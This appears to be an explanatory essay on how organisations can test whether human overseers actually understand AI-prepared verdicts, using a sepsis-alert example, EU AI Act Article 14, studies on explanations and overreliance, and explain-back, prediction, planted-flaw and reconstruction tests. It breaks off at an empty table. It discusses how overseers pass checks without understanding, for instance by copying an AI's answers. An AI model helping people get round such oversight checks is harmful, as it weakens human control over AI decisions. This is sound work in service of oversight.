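# Tests of whether an overseer understands an AI-prepared verdict

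## Why approving a verdict does not show that it was understood

An AI-prepared verdict is a conclusion, with supporting reasons, that an AI system has reached and a person must accept or reject. It may concern a single case, such as a loan application, or a policy, such as whether a hospital should keep using a piece of software. The person responsible for this decision is the overseer. Organisations use overseers partly to catch the AI's mistakes, and an overseer who does not know why a verdict is supposed to hold is poorly equipped to notice when it doesn't. Tests of understanding are attempts to find out whether the overseer knows why the verdict is supposed to hold.

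In this invented example, a hospital uses a sepsis alert, software that warns staff when a patient shows signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital asks an AI system whether to keep the alert, and the AI writes a report recommending that it does. Before the alert was introduced, 400 of 5,000 patients died (8.0%), compared with 325 of 5,000 (6.5%) afterward. According to the report, patients were equally ill in both periods. The overseer is the hospital's medical director, who has to decide whether to keep the alert.

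Three separate facts about the director's decision are easy to confuse. The verdict is correct if the hospital should keep the alert. The director endorses the verdict if she accepts it, however little she grasps of the reasons for it. She understands it if she can use those reasons to say why the verdict holds, when it would fail and what follows from it.

A verdict can be correct, endorsed or understood without being either of the other two. Suppose the recommendation is sound, but the director only skims it and turns it down because the nurses complain about the noise. The verdict is correct, but she has neither endorsed nor understood it. If the recommendation is mistaken and she signs it after reading only the title, she has endorsed a wrong verdict without understanding it. If she instead works through a mistaken recommendation line by line, sees exactly what it rests on, doubts that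 basis and refuses to sign, she has understood a verdict that is wrong and that she rejects.

Understanding does not guarantee a good decision either. The director may follow the argument perfectly and approve a verdict that rests on a figure she could not have known was false. But the harder case for anyone testing overseers is a correct verdict that she approves without understanding, because her signature and the patients' outcomes are the same as if she had understood it. Her lack of understanding will not show until the AI gets a verdict wrong, and perhaps not even then.

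### What approval rates and accuracy leave out

An organisation can most easily measure how often its overseers approve verdicts and how often their decisions turn out right, but an overseer who understands nothing can score well on both.

Suppose an AI system is right in 950 of 1,000 verdicts. An overseer who approves all of them unread is also right 950 times. A second overseer studies every verdict and rejects 20 of the 50 wrong ones, but also rejects 20 correct ones. She is right 950 times too (930 correct verdicts approved and 20 wrong ones rejected). Both overseers are 95% accurate, but it would be odd to say that they understood the verdicts equally well. Their approval rates differ slightly, at 100% and 96%, but an overseer who rejected 40 verdicts at random would also approve 96%.

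The more accurate the AI, the less an overseer's accuracy shows about whether they understood its verdict, because the overseer can score well just by deferring to it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern throughout earlier research on AI explanations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%. The help made people more accurate, but the AI would have been more accurate still without them. In a set-up like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their score, whether or not they understand its reasons.

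High accuracy can also come from the overseer's own knowledge. An experienced doctor may reach the right decision through her own reasoning, without ever looking at the AI's argument. Her decision is then no evidence that she could explain the basis for the AI's verdict.

### Whether showing the reasons helps

An obvious remedy is to show overseers the AI's reasons as well as its answer, so that they can accept good verdicts and reject bad ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 online workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. On the review tasks, they paid a little for each correct decision and a bonus for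 scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a number. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases (for the reviews) or a short written argument (for the logic questions). People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their results. On beer reviews, participants averaged 89% with the confidence number only and 88% when they also saw the AI's highlighted words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right were cancelled out by the losses when it was wrong.

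The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to anyone who read the review, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also tended to feel helped when there was little evidence that they had been. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw explanations adjusted to the AI's confidence called its assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

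The AI systems in that study were small text classifiers, and highlighted words give little explanation. A chatbot's fluent paragraphs might do better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with text from commercial chatbots. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the share of cases in which participants' final answer matched Theta's.

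| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers starts out high because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.)

So the older result held up, since an explanation on its own raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Two other measurements bear more directly on understanding. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and they rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

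By contrast, sources on their own lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and slightly raised agreement with right ones. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, which users cannot count on. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

The most telling result concerns three explanations that contradicted the answers they came with. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil at about 213 million people and the continent at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants noticed such contradictions some of the time, and agreed with these answers less often than with wrong answers whose explanations were consistent (69.7% against 83.3%). Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions, and there were only three questions, so the exact size of the drop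 means little. But about seven in ten still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted, which is harder to explain away. Participants who did so either did not read the explanation or did not use it.

The participants in both experiments were paid strangers who spent about a minute on trivia. A medical director who is responsible for patients has better reasons to read carefully, but neither experiment shows how much better she would do. They do show that we can't assume someone understood a verdict just because they approved it with the reasons in front of them.

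### What European law requires of overseers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically, or more than is warranted. It can lead an overseer to approve a verdict without understanding it, but so can time pressure. An overseer with too many verdicts to review may approve some that she doesn't particularly trust. An overseer without automation bias may also lack understanding. For example, she may be suspicious of the machine and reject every third verdict regardless of its content, without having understood any of them.

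The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The current text of its article on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

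Under this wording, overseers must be enabled to understand mainly the system, meaning what it does well and where it tends to fail. The medical director could know a lot about this and still be unable to say why this particular recommendation holds. The duty to enable correct interpretation of the output comes closer to requiring that, but it does not define what a correct interpretation includes. The word "enable" also limits what is required. A supplier can give overseers everything they need in order to understand, and Article 14 does not require anyone to find out whether they have understood. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it does generally require two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it gives no method for telling whether either of them understood the match.

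Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it loosened a related duty on the "AI literacy" of staff. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

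The delay was partly due to late technical standards. These matter because a system that conforms to an official standard counts as complying with the law. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for one on human oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had come out by then, and the rest were still in development. So there is still no official account of what evidence would show that an overseer understands.

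### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) argues that such evidence will be hard to get because the two obvious ways of getting it have opposite weaknesses.

An auditor can, with little effort, turn the requirements of Article 14 into a checklist and tick off the items. Langer and colleagues give examples: someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, the overseer has received adequate training, and there is a stop button. An organisation could satisfy all of these by showing the overseer a training video and installing a stop button. The items record what the organisation has provided and do not test the overseer's understanding.

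The alternative is to run an experiment. Researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors, step in when they should and correctly override bad decisions. This yields real evidence, but it requires people trained in experimental methods and often several studies before the answer is reliable. Somebody also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment whenever the AI or the staff change, and the results may not carry over to another setting. The paper is a position paper and reports no trial of either method, but the work of Bansal and colleagues shows some of the difficulty. They needed around 100 participants for each version of each task to learn whether explanations helped, and they found a different pattern for book reviews than for beer reviews, although the two tasks are very similar.

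Langer and colleagues propose using a checklist, and running an experiment where the checklist leaves things unclear. They concede that this does not settle what to measure. Whether an overseer "understands" a system's limitations is a psychological question, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Until there is, an organisation can present almost any arrangement as compliant, especially after the fact. A general standard may not solve this problem, because Langer and colleagues expect the skills an overseer needs to vary with the setting. The draft European standard on transparency and human oversight is not specific to any sector, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (ISS, 2026).

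Four tests examine one overseer about one verdict, and they are more thorough than the tick-box but more modest than the full experiment. In the explain-back test, the overseer states in their own words why the verdict holds, and a grader marks the statement. In the prediction test, an examiner changes the facts or assumptions behind the verdict, the overseer says whether and how the verdict changes, and the examiner checks the answer. In the planted-flaw test, the examiner puts an error into the verdict or its reasons and sees whether the overseer finds it. In unaided reconstruction, the overseer rebuilds the argument for the verdict without access to the AI or its report.

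## What understanding consists of and what makes a test of it valid

In all four tests, the overseer has to do something with the verdict, and none relies on her own opinion of how well she understands it. This assumes that understanding consists of things a person can do, or at least shows itself in them. That assumption needs some defence, because the meaning of understanding is unsettled in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that the field still has no clear definition of understanding and that researchers seldom investigate the concept.

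### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that to understand why something is so, a person must know the reason and grasp how it bears on the conclusion. The medical director may correctly believe that the hospital should keep the sepsis alert because deaths fell among equally ill patients, yet lack this grasp if she believes it only because she read it in the report's summary. Hills compares the grasp to having the relationship between reason and conclusion under one's control. Someone with that control can follow another person's explanation, give it in her own words, and draw the conclusion when she learns the reasons, and she can do the same in similar cases.

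The ability to judge similar cases is the hardest part of understanding to fake. Suppose another hospital introduces an alert for kidney failure and deaths fall from 5% to 4%, but the hospital also opened a new intensive care ward that year. A director who understands the sepsis argument should see that it does not apply here, because the new ward could explain the fall. One who has only memorised the summary will notice that deaths fell after an alert was introduced, and will probably recommend keeping this alert too.

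The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a related account of causal explanation by another philosopher, James Woodward. In his account, an explanation combines a general relationship with the facts of the case to show how the outcome would have differed if the facts had been different. It thereby answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, a law of physics explains the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, and the same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them fails to become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

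For the sepsis report, this means the director should know which facts matter to the recommendation and which do not. If the 325 deaths after the alert was introduced had been among 4,000 patients instead of 5,000, the death rate would have been 8.1%, with no improvement to credit to the alert. Whether the alert flashes red or blue makes no difference to the argument. She should also have some idea of how far a fact can change before the recommendation fails. The encyclopedia's example of such a limit is a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. The recommendation would still hold if there were a slight difference in how ill the patients were, but not if the difference were large.

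Woodward's account is about causes, so applying it to verdicts takes some care. "How many patients would have died without the alert?" is about the hospital. "Would these figures still justify the recommendation if the later patients had been less ill?" is about the argument. "Would the AI still have recommended keeping the alert?" is about the software, which might recommend alerts whatever figures it receives. The director could answer one of these correctly and get the others wrong, so an examiner has to decide which one to ask.

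### Abilities that come apart

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend that their field treat understanding as a set of abilities. Part of their case is practical: researchers can observe whether someone predicts an output correctly, but they cannot observe a mental representation. They also point out that people in different roles need to understand different things. They use the example of an AI system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April, and they sort the relevant abilities into six clusters:

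- Recognising is knowing what an output refers to, such as that tenth place on the list means April's place among the applicants.
- Assessing is judging when an output is inadequate or unreasonable.
- Predicting is anticipating what the system will do with a given input.
- Intervening is acting on the system to get a chosen result, as April does if she rewrites her application to rank higher.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output, or describing how the system's parts produce it.
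- Designing is specifying a whole system that would meet the requirements.

Speith and colleagues arrange these abilities in a pyramid with designing at the top, since some tend to demand more than others. But a person can have a higher ability without a lower one. Someone who knows little about recruitment may be able to explain how the system arrived at April's rank but not to judge whether the rank is appropriate. A correct prediction doesn't always show understanding either, since a careers consultant who has seen hundreds of rankings may predict April's from experience, with no idea how the system works.

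These gaps make it risky to rely on a single test. A director who can explain the sepsis recommendation fluently may be unable to tell whether its evidence is sound, and one who correctly predicts how it would change may be using a pattern she noticed in earlier reports. Speith and colleagues write about understanding an AI system, whereas the director has to understand one recommendation. Assessing, predicting and explaining all have obvious counterparts for a recommendation, and the closest counterpart to designing is building the argument from the evidence.

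### How much an overseer needs to understand

An organisation that has listed the abilities an overseer needs still has to decide how much of each to require. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum for people who are accountable for AI-assisted work. Lin, Ge and colleagues worry that people who keep accepting finished output from an AI will gradually lose the ability to check it, and that nobody will notice because the AI's results will still look good. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the lowest level of task-relevant understanding at which a person in a given role, working with AI assistance, can still exercise meaningful oversight. An overseer below the threshold can still sign verdicts, but she is not in a position to catch or correct a failure.

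The threshold covers three capacities. Verification is the ability to challenge an output by finding unsupported steps or contradictions hidden by fluent wording. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or too uncertain, and to stop or refer the matter to someone else. In the sepsis case, the director would verify the report by checking the evidence for its claim that patients were equally ill in both periods. If the hospital had no records of how ill the earlier patients were, she would show boundary awareness by declining to decide.

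According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one capacity can't make up for failure in another. If they are right, an examiner should not average the results. A director who scores 95, 95 and 20 out of 100 averages 70, which looks respectable, but she lacks one of the capacities she needs. Their claim may be too strict, though. A director who is poor at checking statistics but knows it can send doubtful reports to a statistician, so her boundary awareness makes up for some of her weakness in verification. This works only if a statistician is available and she doubts the right reports, which is hard for someone who can't check them.

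Lin and colleagues' position paper gives neither a threshold for how much overseers must understand nor a measurement that could be used to set one. They leave to future research both a precise account of what overseers must understand and the studies of which capacities decline under automation. They expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a critical level, but they argue for this without measuring it. If oversight instead declines gradually, there is no natural threshold, and setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk to accept.

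Lin and colleagues include reconstruction among the three required capacities, but their abstract says that the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction". The two statements are consistent if an overseer needs to reconstruct only part of the reasoning. When they describe how to check an overseer, they ask for the "key structure" of the reasoning, and they do not expect software developers to memorise syntax or doctors to diagnose every patient without AI. On this reading, the medical director need not redo the calculations that compare how ill the patients were. She should be able to say that the argument is a before-and-after comparison, that it depends on the patients being equally ill, and that it would fail if something else in the hospital had changed at the same time. Other passages do not fit this reading, because they call for people to be able to replicate the AI's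 reasoning. An examiner who adopts the less demanding requirement has to write down what belongs to the key structure before the test, or she will be tempted to count whatever the overseer happens to remember.

The table shows roughly which abilities each of the four tests samples.

| Test | In Hills's terms | In the terms of Speith and colleagues | In the terms of Lin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
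| Explain-back | Following the explanation and giving it in one's own words | Explaining | Part of reconstruction |
| Prediction | Drawing conclusions from changed reasons, as in similar cases | Predicting | Part of boundary awareness |
| Planted flaw | Following the explanation closely enough to see where it breaks | Assessing | Verification |
| Unaided reconstruction | Giving the explanation and drawing the conclusion without prompts | Explaining, and a little of designing | Reconstruction |

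Boundary awareness has no test of its own. A prediction test covers part of it when some of the changes are large enough to overturn the verdict, and a planted-flaw test can do so when the flaw is an omission, such as removing the evidence on patients' illness from a report. Neither shows whether the overseer would stop the process when colleagues press for an answer. The table also doesn't specify whether the overseer may use an AI during the test, which Lin and colleagues would not allow for their own checks.

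### Why passing a test cannot prove understanding

Even a long and varied test has a limited number of questions, so something could in principle pass it with a list of answers. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses this point in an argument about the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms for a fixed time. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

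Block imagines a machine that works entirely by lookup. Its makers write out every possible typed conversation of, say, an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and sends the next reply from it. The list is finite, because only so much typing fits into an hour, but far too long for any real computer to store. The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence, and concludes that intelligence depends on how something produces its answers as well as on what they are.

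*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his conclusion. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its internal processes. Both sides agree that the machine passes without intelligence, which matters more to a tester than their dispute.

An overseer can't memorise every possible conversation, but she can pass a test without understanding the verdict if she knows the questions in advance. For a test of twenty known yes-or-no questions, she only has to memorise twenty answers. If the examiner draws the twenty questions from a pool of 2,000, memorising the answers is probably more work than learning the argument. Passing still doesn't prove that she understands, but it is much better evidence, because understanding the argument is then the easiest way to pass.

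*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get all their haikus wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can therefore catch them all with a few questions.

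They make this precise by treating a person's interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest possible set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in *F*, and who answers every question as *f\** would, must have the interpretation *f\**. This means that every person who misunderstands the concept gets at least one question wrong. The exam is valid for people because *F* contains all the ways they misunderstand the concept, so it may not be valid for a test-taker who can misunderstand it in some other way.

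Language models turned out to be such test-takers. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write lines that rhymed. Across seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined it correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, compared with the half expected from guessing. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the argument about exams does not depend on them.

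Using a correct definition as the keystone may credit people with understanding they lack, since a pupil can learn a definition by heart. But a test of overseers, too, is valid only if those who misunderstand fail it. Suppose that directors misread the sepsis report in only one way, by thinking that any fall in deaths justifies keeping the alert. The examiner can catch them with one question: would the figures still support the alert if the later patients had been much less ill? The correct answer is no, but these directors would say yes. Suppose that other directors distrust AI reports and think that any change at all would overturn the recommendation. They would correctly answer no, so the examiner also needs a question whose answer is yes, such as whether the figures would still support the alert if the alert had been blue. She can only write questions for the misunderstandings she knows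 of or can imagine.

This is much harder when the overseer has an AI at hand. She can type each question into the AI and copy out the reply without having any interpretation of the argument, right or wrong. The set *F* contains human misunderstandings, so it no longer describes a test-taker whose answers come from an AI. Questions that experienced examiners designed to expose confused people may not expose her, and they are less likely to do so the better the AI is.

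Taking the AI away during the test stops an overseer from copying its answers, but she can still rehearse them beforehand. The day before, she could ask the AI for the forty most likely questions and learn its answers. Some overseers would come to understand the argument this way, since working through forty what-if questions is a reasonable way to study, but others would only remember the answers for a day. To tell them apart, the examiner needs to ask questions that the AI was unlikely to suggest.

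### False passes, false fails and combined tests

No test is perfect, so it helps to know how often people pass without understanding (a false pass) and how often people who do understand fail (a false fail). The director who copies from an AI gets a false pass. An overseer may get a false fail because they are nervous, are working in a second language, or know how to use an argument but are bad at putting it into words. An experienced doctor may also fail because she gives a sound argument of her own when the grader is looking for the AI's.

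In an invented group of 1,000 overseers, half understand the verdict. Of those who understand it, 90% pass the test, and so do 40% of those who don't. So 650 overseers pass, 450 who understand the verdict and 200 who don't. If an organisation knows only that an overseer passed, the chance that she understands the verdict is 450 out of 650, or 69%, up from 50% before the test. Passing is therefore some evidence of understanding, but almost a third of those who pass do not understand the verdict.

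In general, if *b* is the share of overseers who understand, *t* the share of those who then pass, and *f* the false-pass rate, the chance that someone who passes understands is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*. If only 10% of overseers understand, 90 pass the same test with understanding and 360 pass without it, so 20% of those who pass understand. If 90% of overseers understand, 95% of those who pass do. Two organisations could therefore use the same test and be right to trust a pass to very different degrees.

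An organisation might hope to do better by giving two tests. The next table uses the same group of 1,000 and the same pass rates for each test. It assumes that passing one test by luck or skill doesn't change an overseer's chance of passing the other, except in the row where overseers who don't understand use one shortcut for both.

| What counts as a pass | Passes with understanding | Passes without understanding | Chance that a pass means understanding |
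| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 450 | 200 | 69% |
| Both of two tests, false passes independent | 405 | 80 | 84% |
| Both of two tests, one shortcut beats both | 405 | 200 | 67% |
| Either of two tests, false passes independent | 495 | 320 | 61% |

If false passes on the two tests are independent, the second test removes 120 of the 200 people who passed the first without understanding, and the share of people passing who understand rises to 84%. If the same shortcut works on both tests, the second test removes none of the 200. It still wrongly fails 45 people who understood, so the share falls to 67%, slightly lower than with one test.

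So an organisation that combines tests should choose ones that an overseer can't pass with the same shortcut, and require overseers to pass all of them. An overseer who has memorised a good summary might pass both explain-back and unaided reconstruction, but the summary would help her much less to find an error that the examiner had planted in the report. Even when the tests are well chosen, each added test increases false fails. If someone who understands has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, she has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Insisting on every capacity, as Lin and colleagues do, would therefore fail about a third of the overseers who understand, unless the tests were more accurate or people could retake them.

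Lowering the false-pass rate of a single test can help more than adding another test. If 5% of overseers who don't understand the verdict pass, instead of 40%, then 95% of those who pass a single test do understand it. A perfect keystone would reduce the false-pass rate to zero, making every pass conclusive.

The examiner can estimate these rates without already knowing which overseers understand. For the false-pass rate, she can give the test to people who almost certainly don't understand, such as staff who have seen only the recommendation and not the reasons, or people who haven't read the report but may use an AI during the test. Test-takers need the report for a planted-flaw test, so there she could choose people with no training in the subject. If 40% of such a group pass, the test has a false-pass rate of about 40% for that shortcut, however convincing their answers sound. To estimate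 the false-fail rate, she needs people who almost certainly do understand, such as analysts who worked out a similar argument themselves. If she plants flaws, she can also use measures from signal detection theory, which separate skill at spotting errors from a general readiness to object.

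## Explaining the verdict back

In an explain-back test, the grader marks the overseer's answer against a rubric, a written scale that describes what answers of each quality contain. If the answer is vague, the grader asks a follow-up question before deciding whether the overseer has passed. The test can take as little as five minutes and requires only the AI's report and someone who can recognize a good answer.

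### From the prompt to the pass mark

An examiner learns very little by asking, "Do you understand the recommendation?" Doctors and nurses use a form of explain-back called teach-back, in which patients say in their own words what they need to know or do about their health. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns against yes-or-no questions because patients are likely to answer yes whether they understand or not. For the sepsis alert, the examiner could instead ask the medical director, "How do the figures in this report show that the alert is worth keeping?"

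The director can have the report in front of her while she answers. AHRQ lets patients look at their handouts during teach-back, as long as they don't read them out word for word, because teach-back isn't meant to test memory.

The grader then needs a way to tell a good answer from one that is only fluent. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, graded programmers' explanations of AI-written code with a five-level version of the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes). The taxonomy comes from educational research and ranks answers by how well they connect ideas. The table gives the five levels, with invented answers about the sepsis alert.

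| Score | Level | What the answer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pre-structural | Restates the material, goes round in a circle or is irrelevant | "We should keep the alert because 8.0% of patients died before it and 6.5% after it." |
| 2 | Unistructural | Identifies one relevant feature but does not connect ideas | "The patients were equally ill in both periods." |
| 3 | Relational | Explains how the parts work together, and why | "The fall in deaths counts in the alert's favour only if the patients were equally ill. If the later ones had been less ill, fewer would have died anyway." |
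| 4 | Extended abstract (partial) | Begins to address exceptions or limitations | The answer above, plus: "Something else in the hospital may have changed at the same time." |
| 5 | Extended abstract | Addresses exceptions and wider implications, and can generalise | The answer above, plus: "Any before-and-after comparison has this weakness, so I'd like figures from a similar hospital without an alert." |

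The pass mark in that experiment was 3. The first answer is entirely true but fails, because the director could have copied both percentages from the report without knowing what they prove. The second names the fact the comparison depends on but does not say why it matters. The third explains why, so it passes.

This version of the scale omits SOLO's "multistructural" level, which would sit just below the pass mark and covers answers that list several relevant points without connecting them. "Deaths fell, and the patients were equally ill" is such an answer. A director who had only memorised the report's summary might say the same thing, so the examiner should decide before the test that this answer scores 2.

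A follow-up question can settle doubtful cases if it doesn't supply the missing idea. The director has to think of how ill the patients were herself if she is asked "What would make this comparison unfair?", but she only has to say yes if she is asked "Does it matter how ill the patients were?"

The follow-up should also respond to what the overseer said. *ExplainRoute* (2026) compared ways for an AI programming tutor to reply to a learner's explanation of a line of code. A language model rated the replies 2.8 out of 5 on average when the tutor could not see the learner's explanation, and between 4.5 and 4.7 when it could. A tutor that chose between an open request for an explanation and more guided questions did no better than one that always used the same approach. The ratings cover only the replies, and a good reply may still fail to bring out what the learner understands.

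A pass mark means little without the rubric. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 computer science students about programs they had submitted. It also scored answers from 1 to 5, but gave a 3 to an answer that described what the code does without explaining why. Under Sankaranarayanan's rubric, that answer would normally fail. If an organisation announces that all its overseers scored at least 3 out of 5, they may be able to explain the verdict or only to describe it.

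### Why overseers overrate their own understanding

People are bad at rating their own understanding, so the director's rating of hers would be a poor substitute for a test, though easier to collect. People tend to think they understand how things work in more depth than they do, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

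Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so the director's medical training would not necessarily protect her.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four likely causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They think that because they can name the parts of something, they know how those parts work. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how far theirs falls short. They also rarely practise explaining complicated things. An overseer who reads a well-written AI report is exposed to all four. The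 director may recognise each sentence and know the phrase "before-and-after comparison", and mistake that for understanding the argument.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who had read an AI's explanations. In a study with 40 moderated participants and another with 107 online workers, participants played private lenders on a fictional loan website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers tested them on it. But they had to work out the AI's general behaviour from 16 examples, which is harder than following one argument, so the director might overrate her understanding by less.

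Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. *How does this work?* can refer to a device's inner mechanism or to how to operate it, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer the second, easier question. If so, someone who rates her understanding of zippers highly because she can do up a coat is less mistaken than she appears.

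The wording of an explain-back prompt matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a summary of experiments by Philip Fernbach and colleagues on political opinions. When people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, their illusion of understanding weakened and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when they listed reasons for preferring the policy. A director asked for her reasons could say that deaths fell, that the nurses trust the alert and that other hospitals have one, without connecting any of this to the verdict. A question that begins "How do the figures show...?" is harder to answer with a list.

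AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts this because people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Explanations can also make people overrate the AI. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people AI systems' answers to questions about pictures. For half the items, the researchers had secretly given the system a black-and-white version of the picture, which made it answer wrongly. Participants who also saw the system's explanations generally rated its competence higher than those who saw only its answers, even when it had lacked the colours. The systems were small by current standards, but the result matters because an overseer who trusts an AI too much has little reason to check whether she follows its argument.

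An examiner can still use self-ratings by collecting one before the explanation and one after. A large drop may persuade the director to read the report again. The ratings can't replace the grade, since some people will explain badly and still rate their understanding highly.

### The explanation gate

Unusually, Sankaranarayanan's experiment followed an explain-back test with a practical task. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses in the United States. They knew basic JavaScript, a programming language, but had no professional experience with React, a toolkit for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a web application that helped students choose courses and avoid timetable clashes.

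Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three conditions. The first group worked without AI. The second had unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could insert its code with a click. The third had the same AI, but an "Explanation Gate" blocked the AI's code until the participant had explained its "causal logic" and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the application tracked).

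A second language model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation with the SOLO rubric. If the score was below 3, the model asked two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again, as often as necessary. On average, participants reached this gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they repeated variable names or the wording of their request to the AI without explaining any cause and effect.

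Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away from everyone and put a bug into each program by removing the instructions that made it wait for the database to reply and the code that corrected the screen if saving failed. A student would see a course appear on the timetable, then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| Group | Average score of the finished application | Average building time | Failed the repair |
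| --- | --- | --- | --- |
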